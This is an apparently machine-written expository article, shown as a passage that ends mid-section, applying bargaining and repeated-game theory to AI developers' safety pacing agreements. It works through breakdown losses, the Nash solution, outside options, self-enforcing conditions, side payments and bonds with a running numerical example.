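# Credibility of safety commitments when parties face unequal losses from breakdown

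## Commitments, breakdown and unequal losses

A safety commitment is a promise by a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) to hold back in some way, such as by training new systems more slowly or delaying a release until it has finished testing. A developer that holds back alone risks losing customers to its rivals, so each would like the others to make the same promise. If no court or regulator enforces the agreement, each side keeps its word only while it prefers the agreement to what would follow if the agreement collapsed. One side may have much more to lose from a collapse than the other, which affects the terms they agree on and how far each can believe the other's promises.

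Economists developed most of the theory for other cases, such as wage negotiations and nuclear deterrence, and its application to AI developers is recent. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied when two profit-seeking firms would do that without a government forcing them to. They use "pacing" to mean advancing capabilities only as fast as safety advances, and "racing" to mean developing at full speed. Each firm may reason that if it slows down, its rival will press ahead.

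### Commitment and credibility

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described commitment as voluntarily and irreversibly giving up freedom of choice. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay no more than $16,000. Announcing this achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would pay more if pressed. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would rather not buy. A seller who knows about the bet must then choose between accepting $16,000 and keeping the house.

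The $5,000 is a revocation cost, which is what a party loses by backing down from a public commitment. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences noted in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) that commitments with low revocation costs do not win large concessions. Schelling also recognized that the seller in his example could undermine the commitment by seeking out the third person and paying a modest sum for the buyer's release.

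A promise or threat is credible if carrying it out would be in its maker's interest when the time came. A sincere pledge may not be credible, because a company's managers can mean it in January and face quite different incentives in June. A rival deciding whether to rely on the pledge therefore has to consider the incentives they will face in June.

The usual way to test whether a commitment is credible is to reason backward. One starts with the last decision that anybody could face and works out which choice the party facing it would prefer. One then takes that choice as given, moves back to the decision before it, and repeats the process until reaching the first decision. Game theorists call a set of plans subgame perfect if it passes this check at every possible decision, including those the parties never expect to reach. That last condition is important because it rules out empty threats,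 which can pass a weaker test, the Nash equilibrium. The weaker test requires only that neither party could gain by changing its own plan while the other's plan stays fixed. If an empty threat makes the other side comply, its maker never has to carry it out and so loses nothing by planning to. Reinhard Selten defined subgame perfection in 1965, inspired by Schelling's work on credible commitments, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences.

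### Promises and threats

The political scientist Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, defines a threat as a pledge to penalize an opponent who acts against one's wishes, and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits to an opponent who goes along with them. Carrying out either one burdens its maker, but a threat has to be carried out when it fails, and a promise when it works, because the opponent has then complied and expects the benefits.

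The typical promise between two AI developers is "I will hold back", and the typical threat is "I will leave the agreement unless you concede better terms". Schelling observed that an agreement needs promises whenever it leaves either party an incentive to cheat. His example was a corporation's legal "right" to be sued, which is a valuable power because nobody would lend money to a company that creditors could not take to court.

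A developer that would do better on its own can credibly say that it will leave, because it is only announcing what it already prefers to do. Credibility becomes a problem when leaving would hurt both sides. The party making the threat then doesn't want to leave when it makes the threat and would have no reason to leave if the threat failed, so it gains only if the other side believes it.

### A running example

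Two developers, A and B, have agreed to pace their development. The table shows what each earns in one period, depending on who keeps the agreement. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| What happens in the period | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 10 | 10 |
| A alone breaks it | 14 | 0 |
| B alone breaks it | 0 | 14 |
| Both race (breakdown) | 2 | 7 |
| Breakdown loss | 8 | 3 |

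Breakdown means that the parties have reached no agreement, or their agreement has collapsed, and each acts alone. A party's breakdown payoff is what it gets in that case, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement payoff or threat point. Its breakdown loss is its payoff under the agreement minus its breakdown payoff. If A and B each get 10 under the agreement, and their breakdown payoffs are 2 for A and 7 for B, then A's breakdown loss is 8 and B's is 3.

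An outside option is a payoff that a party can take at any moment by leaving the talks for good. It is distinct from what the party gets while an impasse lasts. Economists had often treated the two as interchangeable, which Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) criticised in *An outside option experiment*.

Both developers earn the same under the agreement in the table, so their losses from breakdown differ only because their breakdown payoffs differ. A party can also have much to lose because its share under the agreement is large. If A paid B 2 per period as part of the deal, A would earn 8 and B 12, and their losses from breakdown would be 6 and 5.

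If the two developers deal with each other for only one period, backward reasoning implies that both will race. Suppose A moves first. If A holds back, B can earn 10 by holding back too or 14 by racing, so B races. A foresees this and expects 0 from holding back, so it races as well for a payoff of 2. A ends up with 2 and B with 7, although both would prefer the 10 each would get if both held back. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. The result is the same over a longer relationship if both know when it will end. Both race in the final period whatever has happened before, so neither has any future cooperation to protect in the period before that. They therefore race then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

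Parties can have reason to keep an agreement when they don't know which period will be the last. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, four widget makers agree to restrict supply and keep prices high. Each could profit by selling more than its quota. But each expects to compete with the others for a long time and knows they can undercut its prices until its gain from cheating is gone. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that every party prefers to keep it, even without an outside enforcer, because breaking it leads to breakdown. Schelling argued in 1956 that many agreements hold only because cheating now would destroy valuable opportunities to agree later.

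How much the future counts is the job of the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a party multiplies a payoff for every period it has to wait. In the running example it is 0.5 for both developers. A payoff of 10 in the next period is worth 5 today, the same payoff a period later is worth 2.5, and 10 in every period from now on is worth

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20.

Calculated with the same sum, permanent breakdown starting today is worth 4 to A and 14 to B. A loses 16 and B loses 6 compared with an agreement that lasts forever.

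A low discount factor can stand for impatience or for a real chance that the relationship will end. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) models these two motives for settling separately. In one model the bargainers want to agree because they dislike waiting, and in the other because the talks may break down while they wait.

The second reading may be more natural for AI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human cognition on most economic and military tasks. In the repeated version of the game, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Cooperation becomes easier as the game becomes more likely to continue, provided that mutual restraint yields a higher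 payoff per round than mutual acceleration. On this reading, a factor of 0.5 describes developers who do not mind waiting but see an even chance each period that the competition will end.

### Where unequal losses come from

Why would A earn only 2 in breakdown when B earns 7? One reason is that A may be behind. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. The profit per unit of time is

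exp(α × own capability − β × rival's capability), with α > β > 0.

The leader therefore earns exp((α + β) × gap) times as much as the follower. With α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and a gap of 2, for instance, it earns about 2.7 times as much. If both firms race at the same top speed, the gap never closes and the follower stays at that disadvantage. The follower can catch up if the leader pauses, so it loses that chance in a breakdown.

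A leader who thinks disaster is likely could still lose more from breakdown, because in the same model a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, and the leader's are larger. The running example assumes that the disadvantage of being behind outweighs this.

Another possible reason is that B has other business to fall back on, though income that arrives whether or not the agreement holds does not change B's loss from breakdown. Suppose A sells only access to its AI models, while B is a division of a large company that earns 100 per period from advertising in either case. B's side then gets 110 under the agreement and 107 in breakdown, so its loss is still 3.

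A developer's other business reduces its loss from breakdown only if that business does better in breakdown than it would have under the agreement, perhaps because the company can move engineers and computers into it when the AI race goes badly. Wealth alone does not make a developer indifferent to breakdown, but other business can also help it survive. A bad year that a diversified company would absorb might bankrupt a specialised one, which would then lose all its later profits too.

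The developers may also bear different shares of the harm from an accident. Abraham and colleagues give their two countries identical payoffs, with an equal cost to both if either accelerates. They acknowledge as limits of the model that one country might gain more from being first, or might be better able to push the risks of AGI onto others. In their one-shot game, a country whose rival holds back will accelerate if the gain from a better chance of coming first exceeds its cost from the added risk. If the two countries' costs differ, one may want to accelerate when its rival holds back, while the other prefers to hold back too.

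Accident harm also affects more than one row of the table. An accident can happen when only one side races, so a developer that would bear a large share of the harm has less to gain from breaking the agreement alone, as well as more to lose from breakdown. Harm to the public, however large, adds to a developer's breakdown loss only if the developer pays for it or cares about it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster affects the firms only by ending their profits, and they remark that pacing would be easier to support if firms took social losses into account.

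### The two effects of a large breakdown loss

A would lose 8 from a breakdown. A loss this large makes A's promise easier to believe and its threat to leave harder to believe.

Either developer can gain 4 (14 − 10) by breaking the agreement alone for one period. The breakdown that follows may deter this, but A would lose 8 per period and B only 3. B therefore has better grounds for trusting A than A has for trusting B, although whether either promise passes the full test also depends on the discount factor.

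Suppose that A demands better terms and threatens to leave otherwise. B has little reason to give in, because it knows that if it refuses, A can earn 10 by staying but only 2 by leaving. The same threat from B is also doubtful, because B would earn 10 by staying and 7 by leaving, but B would lose much less than A by carrying it out. The economist Rasmusen builds a bargaining model on the similar intuition that the party with the larger share loses more from breakdown and so has less incentive to be tough.

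A's threats are weak only when it threatens to abandon a working agreement. Its threat to race if B races is credible, because once B has broken the agreement, A gets 0 by holding back and 2 by racing.

A's threat to leave can still work even though leaving would hurt A more than B. Schelling noted that a driver can successfully threaten to smash an old car with a new one if the other driver believes him. Slantchev likewise rejects the common view that a credible threat has to hurt its target more than its maker. The obstacle is A's own loss of 8 per period. A could still make the threat believable by arranging to lose more than that if it backed down, as the house buyer did with his bet.

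## How breakdown losses set the terms of an agreement

In the running example, A and B each earn 10 per period while they keep the agreement, but they don't have to settle on those terms. B would earn 7 without A, while A would earn only 2 without B, so B might ask for money in return for holding back. We assume for now that both know all the payoffs, can pay each other, and will keep whatever they sign, so they have 20 per period to divide.

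### The Nash bargaining solution

The usual starting point is the rule proposed by Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*. A party's gain from agreeing is the same amount as its breakdown loss, and Nash's solution is the division that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

maximize (A's share − 2) × (B's share − 7), where the shares add up to 20.

Agreement yields 20 in total and breakdown yields 9, so the parties gain 11 by agreeing. If A gains g, B gains 11 − g, and the product g × (11 − g) is largest when g is 5.5. A therefore gets 7.5 and B gets 12.5. Since each earns 10 before any payment, A pays B 2.5 per period.

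Nash did not simply assume that the product was the right thing to maximize. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only this rule meets all of them. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, lists four:

- Efficiency: no other available agreement would make both parties better off.
- Symmetry: swapping the labels on the two parties does not change the outcome.
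- Invariance: the units in which one measures a party's utility do not matter.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the parties would not have chosen leaves their choice unchanged.

In the example, the first two conditions largely determine the split. Nash set each party's utility to zero at the point of no cooperation. Measured from there, A and B are in identical positions, with a gain of 11 to share. Symmetry requires equal gains and efficiency requires that they share the full 11, so each gains 5.5. The other two conditions matter when the parties value money differently or cannot pay each other.

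With this payment, the breakdown losses of 8 and 3 become 5.5 each, so B has more reason to preserve the agreement than before and A has less. (Whether either would actually keep it depends on the temptation to cheat as well.)

With 20 to divide, A's share under the Nash solution is

(20 + A's breakdown payoff − B's breakdown payoff) / 2.

If B's breakdown payoff rises from 7 to 8, its share rises from 12.5 to 13. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (van Damme and Lang, 2024) points out that under all the major bargaining solutions, a better breakdown payoff moves the outcome in a party's favour, or at least not against it. Van Damme and Lang also find this idea in *Getting to Yes*, a popular negotiation manual, which advises readers to improve their best alternative to an agreement. Such an improvement is harder to exploit if the other side cannot verify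 it.

Under the formula, B gains as much by lowering A's breakdown payoff by 1 as by raising its own by 1. This is awkward for safety because a developer that expects to negotiate next year may have a reason to race harder this year, if doing so would leave it further ahead should the talks fail.

The theory predicts that two rational parties would accept a division of 7.5 and 12.5, with B getting more because it would lose less from a breakdown. This does not make the division just. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) caution in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that the theory has little bearing on what a just agreement would be or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute.

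### Alternating offers

Nash's conditions describe an outcome but not the negotiation that leads to it. Ariel Rubinstein modeled such a negotiation in 1982. In his model, one party proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round. They can continue forever, but both are impatient.

Suppose that neither party earns anything until they agree, and that each has a discount factor of 0.9 per round. A round of talks may last only days, so this is closer to 1 than the 0.5 that applies to a whole period in the running example. The party that receives an offer can refuse and become the proposer in the next round. It will therefore accept 0.9 times what a proposer gets. If the proposer's share is x, then

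20 − x = 0.9x, so x = 20 / 1.9 ≈ 10.5.

The proposer gets about 10.5, the other party gets about 9.5, and they agree in the first round. As the rounds become shorter, the advantage of going first disappears and the split approaches 10 and 10.

This assumes the two are equally impatient. If B discounted the future at twice A's rate, A would get two-thirds of the 20 when the rounds are very short. The split can be even more lopsided if each round of delay costs each party a fixed sum. The party with the lower cost then gets everything if it makes the first offer. Otherwise, it gets everything except an amount equal to its own cost of one round.

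The breakdown payoffs of 2 and 7 first affect the agreement in the second model from the 1986 paper by Binmore and colleagues, where a risk of breakdown replaces impatience. Suppose that after each refusal there is a 10 percent chance that an outside event ends the talks for good. A party that refuses an offer has a 90 percent chance of becoming the proposer and a 10 percent chance of getting only its breakdown payoff. It will therefore accept a gain over its breakdown payoff equal to 0.9 times the proposer's gain. Since the two gains add up to 11, the proposer gains about 5.8 and the other party about 5.2. If A proposes first, it gets 7.8 and B gets 12.2. If B proposes first, A gets 7.2 and B gets 12.8.

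As the risk shrinks towards zero, both results approach 7.5 and 12.5, the Nash solution. The breakdown payoffs count in full even when breakdown is very unlikely, because the risk of breakdown is the only thing that pushes these parties to settle. Each weighs what it would lose in a breakdown against what it could gain by holding out for one more round, and when the risk is small, that gain is small too.

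### Outside options

Now suppose B could get 7 by leaving the talks for good, perhaps by selling its AI division to a company in another industry. Suppose also that neither developer earns anything during an impasse, because a regulator has suspended both until they agree. B demands 12.5 and threatens to leave if A refuses.

A can ignore B's threat to leave, because B can expect about 10 if the talks continue and only 7 if it leaves. The split therefore stays at 10 and 10. Under the outside option principle, an outside option affects the terms only if it is worth more than the share its owner would get anyway. In that case, the owner gets the value of the option and no more. If both parties have outside options worth more than their shares, they reach no agreement.

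The table shows how much the distinction matters. The middle column keeps A's breakdown payoff at 2, and the right-hand column is for the case where an impasse is worth nothing to either party. Both columns are for very short rounds.

| What B would get without A | B's share if this is a breakdown payoff | B's share if this is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 10 |
| 7 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 14 | 10 |
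| 12 | 15 | 12 |
| 15 | 16.5 | 15 |

In intermediate cases, both impatience and the risk of a forced breakdown push the parties to settle. If the two pressures are equally strong, the formula in the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues halves the breakdown payoffs. A and B then start from 1 and 3.5 and share the remaining 15.5 equally, so A gets 8.75 and B gets 11.25.

Real AI developers would probably keep racing while they negotiated. The 2 and 7 would then be their earnings during the impasse, like the income a company and its workers have during a strike. In the survey, such earnings replace the breakdown payoffs in Nash's formula, so the split is again 7.5 and 12.5, even if nothing ever forces the talks to end.

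The developers may therefore have reason to dispute the rules for the negotiating period. If both had to stop work until they agreed, and B could get its 7 only by leaving, A would get 10 instead of 7.5 and B would get 10 instead of 12.5. So A would have a reason to propose such a pause, and B to refuse it.

The outside option principle also depends on when a party can leave. In the standard model, a party can leave only after refusing an offer, which gives the other side a last chance to keep it at the table. Avner Shaked studied a version in which a party can leave after the *other* side refuses, as a caller might hang up the telephone. That party can then declare an offer final. Several outcomes are possible, and in some of them the other side believes the declaration. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2021) instead assumes that backing down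 from a demand is costly. The result departs from Nash's solution, and Dutta finds that these costs help determine the ratio of the two parties' gains.

### When toughness can wreck the talks

Rational parties in the alternating-offers model settle at once, so breakdown never happens, although the possibility of it shapes their agreement. Breakdown can happen in Rasmusen's model, where two parties divide a pie of size 1 and each chooses how tough to be without seeing the other's choice. In his first example, both parties get nothing if bargaining breaks down, and the probability of that is their total toughness divided by 12. Otherwise, each party's share of the pie equals its share of the total toughness.

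Each party chooses a toughness of 3, which gives a 50 percent chance of breakdown. If they reach an agreement, they split the pie equally. The 50 percent figure comes from the particular formula for the risk. Rasmusen shows that a steeper formula can make breakdown as unlikely as one wishes without changing the equal split.

The split is equal because a larger share makes a party less willing to be tough. The same reasoning applies to unequal breakdown payoffs, which Rasmusen's examples leave out. If A and B were dividing 20 and would get 2 and 7 from a breakdown, equal toughness would let each expect 10 from an agreement. Being slightly tougher would then risk 8 for A but only 3 for B, so B would choose to be tougher. Solving his first example with these numbers gives A about 8.4 and B about 11.6 if they agree, which favours B by less than Nash's solution does. The chance of breakdown rises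 from 50 to about 65 percent, partly because breakdown is less bad for both parties than in the original example.

Rasmusen also finds that the more risk-averse party gets a smaller share. In one of his calculations, a strongly risk-averse party with a toughness level of 1.64 faces a party that hardly minds risk and has a level of 2.79. These levels give the more risk-averse party 37 percent of the pie. His table lists 23 percent, but that does not match the toughness levels beside it. Under his formula, the chance of breakdown is also about 37 percent, because the more risk-averse party is much less tough and its opponent does not make up the difference.

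Risk aversion also lowers a party's share in Nash's solution, although Nash's bargainers always agree and so face no risk of breakdown. The effect comes from the shape of the utility function. If A's utility were the square root of its payoff, its share would fall from 7.5 to about 6.8. A specialised developer with little to fall back on may therefore both have a low breakdown payoff and be more afraid of ending up with it.

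Adding more developers makes agreement harder. When Rasmusen extends his first example, the chance of breakdown rises to 67 percent with three parties and 90 percent with ten. Each party has only a small share to lose, and its toughness mostly puts the others' shares at risk. In the alternating-offers model with three parties, any division can be an equilibrium if the parties are patient enough, so breakdown losses no longer determine the terms.

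### Can developers divide restraint and pay for it?

The payment of 2.5 from A to B assumes that the developers can adjust their terms by small amounts. Some forms of restraint allow this. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models effort as the share of its resources that a lab devotes to research, which can take any value. A limit on the computing power used for training can also be adjusted gradually. Amodei also raised the possibility of capability checkpoints, which a model would have to pass before its developer could continue. A checkpoint is harder to adjust in small steps, although the parties can still bargain over where to set it.

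Money would make small adjustments easy, and some recent models of AI competition assume it is available. In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), two competitors who strike a deal raise their combined value, and each receives half the increase. If they start with 2 and 7 and the deal raises the total to 20, they end up with 7.5 and 12.5. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) applies Nash's solution to the fees that companies pay for access to a language model. These fees pay for an ordinary commercial service, and the provider and its customers choose their safety investments separately.

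Paying a rival to slow down is legally much riskier. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could count as a restriction of output under American antitrust law. If a court found that the agreement had no purpose besides restricting output, a safety justification would probably not save it. The firm thinks a court would treat developers quite differently if they invested jointly in safety research but each set its own timetable. In September 2026, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* reported on a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow AI development.

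Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver for coordination on safety, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane thought the three companies could work together without one. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, current and former antitrust officials also doubted that developers needed an exemption. However, the existing guidance on sharing safety information does not settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace of development. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement to slow down was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

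Suppose A cannot pay B in money. A could still compensate B by occasionally letting it race alone. In each such period B would earn 14 and A nothing, so A would give up 10 to make B better off by 4. Under the Nash solution, B now races alone in only one period out of forty, giving A an average of 9.75 and B an average of 10.1. Because this form of compensation is so inefficient, B's stronger position in breakdown hardly improves its terms.

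An inability to make payments could also prevent an agreement. If B's breakdown payoff were 11, B would reject equal terms of 10 each, even though the two could still earn a total of 20 with an agreement and only 13 without one. A payment from A of slightly more than 1 would persuade B to accept. If A could not pay, it would have to let B race alone in more than a quarter of all periods, which would defeat much of the purpose of a safety agreement.

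Existing contracts may reduce what the developers have to divide. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments lasting years. A developer that must pay for computers it cannot fully use earns less from a slowdown. If this cut A's earnings under the agreement from 10 to 7 and left the breakdown payoffs unchanged, there would be 17 to divide. A would end up with 6 and B with 11. B would bear half the cost of A's contracts by receiving a smaller payment from A.

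### Is mutual racing what both expect?

Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other without its consent. AI developers do not meet this condition, since B's decision to race lowers A's profits whether A consents or not. What each developer gets after a breakdown therefore depends on what the other does.

Nash dealt with this in 1953 by adding an earlier stage, in which each party commits itself to what it will do if the talks fail. The two then bargain with the resulting payoffs as their breakdown payoffs. In the running example, each developer can threaten either to race or to hold back:

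| Threats if the talks fail | A's share of the 20 | B's share of the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| A races, B holds back | 17 | 3 |
| A holds back, B races | 3 | 17 |
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |

A and B each get better terms by threatening to race, whatever the other threatens. Both therefore make that threat, and the split is again 7.5 and 12.5. Nash's result requires binding threats, which are often hard to arrange. That isn't a problem in this example, because each party would choose to race anyway if the talks failed and only one period remained.

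A longer relationship is more complicated because the parties keep making strategic choices while they disagree. Busch and Wen, in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, object that standard bargaining models ignore these choices. Two developers without an agreement still watch each other and can respond to what they see. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one possible pattern without a binding deal is that the follower always races, while the leader races until its capabilities are a chosen distance ahead of safety, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up.

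If B would sometimes pause on its own because it feared a disaster, breakdown would be less harmful than the running example assumes. Suppose this raised the breakdown payoffs from 2 to 5 for A, which could use the pauses to catch up, and from 7 to 8 for B. The Nash solution would then give A 8.5 and B 11.5, so A would pay B 1.5 per period instead of 2.5. Until the two have agreed on terms, B therefore has a reason to hide any intention to pause on its own.

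## When each party will keep its promise

So far we have assumed that both developers keep any agreement they sign. Now suppose that no court will enforce the agreement, so each developer keeps it only while that is more profitable than breaking it. We start with the case where neither pays the other and each earns 10 per period.

### The condition for a self-enforcing agreement

Suppose each developer holds back as long as the other has always done so, and both race forever after the first breach. By breaking the agreement, B gains 4 in the current period but suffers its breakdown loss of 3 in every later one. If the discount factor is δ, losing 1 in every period from the next one onwards costs δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ / (1 − δ) today. A developer therefore keeps the agreement if

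gain from one period of cheating ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × breakdown loss.

Solving for the discount factor gives

δ ≥ gain / (gain + breakdown loss).

The minimum discount factor at which a party keeps its promise is 4/12, or 1/3, for A and 4/7, or about 0.57, for B. Both have a discount factor of 0.5, which makes δ / (1 − δ) equal to 1, so each compares its gain of 4 directly with its breakdown loss. A keeps its promise because it would lose 8, while B breaks its promise because it would lose only 3.

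Although A is reliable, the agreement fails because A can work out that B will race. Both therefore race from the first period, even though B too would be better off under a lasting agreement.

Whether the agreement holds depends on the party with the least to lose, as long as both face the same temptation and care equally about the future. Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, explain that firms may discount future profits differently because some pay higher interest on their capital and some have managers with shorter horizons. If A had to borrow on bad terms and its discount factor fell to 0.3, its loss of 8 per period would be worth only about 3.4 today. A would then break the agreement for a gain of 4, despite having more to lose than B.

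### Can A threaten something worse?

Much of this theory comes from the study of cartels, whose members agree to keep prices high and cannot sue each other for breaking the agreement because it is illegal. Economists generally expect cartels of unequal firms to be fragile. A firm with low costs has more to gain from cheating and less to fear from retaliation, since it does fairly well under ordinary competition. In *Optimal Collusion under Cost Asymmetry*, Miklós-Thal (2008) accepts that such a firm may be more tempted to cheat but argues that its rivals can punish it harder than economists had assumed.

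Suppose one firm can make a product for 4 and its rival for 6. If the cartel collapses, the usual prediction is a price of 6, at which the efficient firm serves the whole market and earns 2 per unit. But the rival could also charge 4, and the efficient firm would then have to match that price and earn nothing. The rival would lose 2 on any unit it sold, but it loses nothing as long as all customers buy from the efficient firm. Miklós-Thal admits that some readers may find this behaviour unattractive. She shows that, if the firms are patient enough, the rival needs to price below its cost only for an initial phase, after which cooperation resumes.

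With punishments this harsh, two unequal firms can sustain some collusion at the same discount factor as two equal ones, 0.5. But unequal firms still find the most profitable agreements harder to sustain unless they can pay each other.

A cannot punish B more harshly than by holding it to 7, because B can secure 7 by racing whatever A does. If A could hold B to 6, B's breakdown loss would rise to 4, and B would be only just willing to keep its promise.

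### Paying the party with less to lose

A can also make the agreement more attractive to B. Suppose that at the end of every period in which both have held back, A pays B an amount t. B now earns 10 + t per period under the agreement. If it races, it gets 14 once, receives no payment and then earns 7 per period. At a discount factor of 0.5, B complies if

2 × (10 + t) ≥ 14 + 7, so t ≥ 0.5.

A earns 10 − t under the agreement. If A races, it gets 14, keeps its money and then earns 2 per period. It complies if

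2 × (10 − t) ≥ 14 + 2, so t ≤ 2.

A could also hold back all period and then refuse to pay. It would save t today but lose 8 − t in every later period, so it will pay as long as t is at most 4. Any payment between 0.5 and 2 therefore satisfies every condition. Halac (2012) makes the general point that the value of a relationship limits the payments each party can credibly promise.

The timing of the payment also affects whether each party keeps its promise. If A pays at the start of each period, B can take the money and then race, so B needs a larger payment to keep its promise. But A can no longer skip that period's payment and race while B holds back, because B sees at once that A hasn't paid and races too.

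| When A pays | Least that keeps B honest | Most that A will keep paying |
|---|---|---|
| End of each period | 0.5 | 2 |
| Start of each period | 1 | 4 |

Payments work because A has more incentive to comply than it needs. A would lose 8 from a breakdown, when a loss of 4 would be enough to deter it, and by paying B it transfers part of the excess. What matters is then the total. The two developers together could gain 8 by cheating and would lose 11 per period in breakdown, so some payment works whenever

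8 ≤ δ / (1 − δ) × 11, or δ ≥ 8/19 ≈ 0.42.

Without payments, the agreement needed a discount factor of 0.57. Combining the parties' separate conditions into one in this way is a central idea in Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003). Because the conditions are combined, inequality no longer makes the agreement harder to sustain. If both developers had a breakdown payoff of 4.5, keeping the total at 9, they would still need a discount factor of 8/19.

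In Miklós-Thal's model, inequality even helps once the firms can pay each other. The efficient firm makes all the sales and pays its rival to stay out of the market. This raises total profit, and the rival gains little by cheating because its own production is expensive. If the rival could earn only half as much as the efficient firm at the cartel's price, a discount factor of 1/3 would be enough, compared with 1/2 for equal firms. The stronger firm pays the weaker one in her model, the reverse of A paying B in the running example. Total profit also doesn't rise in the running example, because A and B earn 20 between them however unequal they are.

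Some illegal cartels have made such payments. Miklós-Thal mentions dairies in Florida that compensated one another for not bidding on school milk contracts. In the worldwide lysine cartel, firms that sold more than their allotments compensated the others through sales between the firms.

States could do something similar in a treaty. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with an added processor that lets other countries verify how the chips are used. They model an agreement between two powers, in which a breach sets off a race that one side wins. Cooperation is worth 1 to each side, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. The first to break the agreement expects

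value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × its chance of winning.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a side gains from breaking the agreement only if it has at least a 74 percent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a side lagging behind could offer concessions to a leader reluctant to join. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would expect 1.08 from a race and 1 from the agreement, so a concession worth slightly more than 0.08 would be enough. The lagging side would expect only 0.27 from a race, so it would still be much better off with the agreement after making the concession. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that one weakness of the model is that it treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe.

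### Terms that the weaker bargainer will not keep

Bargaining theory predicted that A would pay B 2.5 per period, but A will not keep paying more than 2 at the end of each period. If A pays 2.5, it earns 7.5 per period, which is worth 15. If it races, it gets 14 now and 2 per period later, which is worth 16. B's strong position in breakdown gets it such good terms that A, initially the reliable party, would now cheat.

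If both developers foresee this, they will not agree on 2.5. In *The Determination of Price and Output Quotas in a Heterogeneous Cartel*, Harrington (1991) selects a cartel's terms by combining subgame perfection with the Nash solution. Applied here, his method gives the payment that maximises (8 − t) × (3 + t) among those both parties would honour. The product rises until t reaches 2.5, so they choose the highest payment both would honour, which is 2. A then gets 8 and B gets 12.

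This agreement has no margin for error because A is indifferent between keeping it and breaking it. A would break it if the discount factor fell below 0.5 or the gain from cheating rose a little. The terms could instead make both parties equally tempted to cheat, as James Friedman assumed in 1971. In the example, that requires a payment of about 1.05, and the agreement then survives down to a discount factor of 0.42. B would give up almost 1 per period for this extra security.

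Alternatively, A could pay the full 2.5 at the start of each period. The table above shows that A would keep making up-front payments of up to 4, so the original division of 7.5 and 12.5 becomes self-enforcing. Paying just 1 of the 2.5 in advance and the rest at the end would be enough. The timing of the payment therefore caused the problem, and developers who could pay only for restraint already shown would still face it.

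Bargaining power and the incentive to comply can also conflict when firms differ in patience. *Bargaining in Collusive Markets* (Andersson, 2006) studies two firms that charge the same high price and divide the market. A firm that undercuts the other gets the whole market for one period and earns nothing afterwards. A firm therefore keeps the agreement only if its market share is at least 1 minus its discount factor. If the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.6, the patient firm needs a share of at least 10 percent and the impatient one at least 40 percent.

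The patient firm is the stronger bargainer because waiting hurts it less. If only bargaining power mattered, it could open the talks by claiming 87 percent, and the impatient firm would accept the remaining 13. But the impatient firm would then cheat, so the patient firm has to offer it 40 percent. B similarly settles for 2 instead of 2.5.

Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, had reached a different answer to the same problem. Andersson reports that he used the Nash solution and found that firms with discount factors above 0.5 would share the market equally, however much their patience differed. When market shares are fixed, a firm's discount factor only multiplies its total payoff by a constant, and such scaling does not affect the Nash solution. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, lets the shares change over time,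 so that the less patient firms begin with the largest share and gradually give it up to the more patient ones.

Disagreements over terms seem to be a serious problem in practice. Andersson quotes a survey by Levenstein and Suslow, which found that bargaining problems were much more likely than secret cheating to undermine cartels. Bargaining problems ended about a quarter of the cartel episodes in the survey.

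### Bonds and hostages

B could also solve the problem itself by depositing a bond with a third party at the start of each period. The third party returns the bond at the end of the period if B has held back and keeps it otherwise. If B cheats, it gains 4 now but loses the bond and 3 in each later period. Those later losses are worth 3 today, so a bond of 1 or more is enough to deter B.

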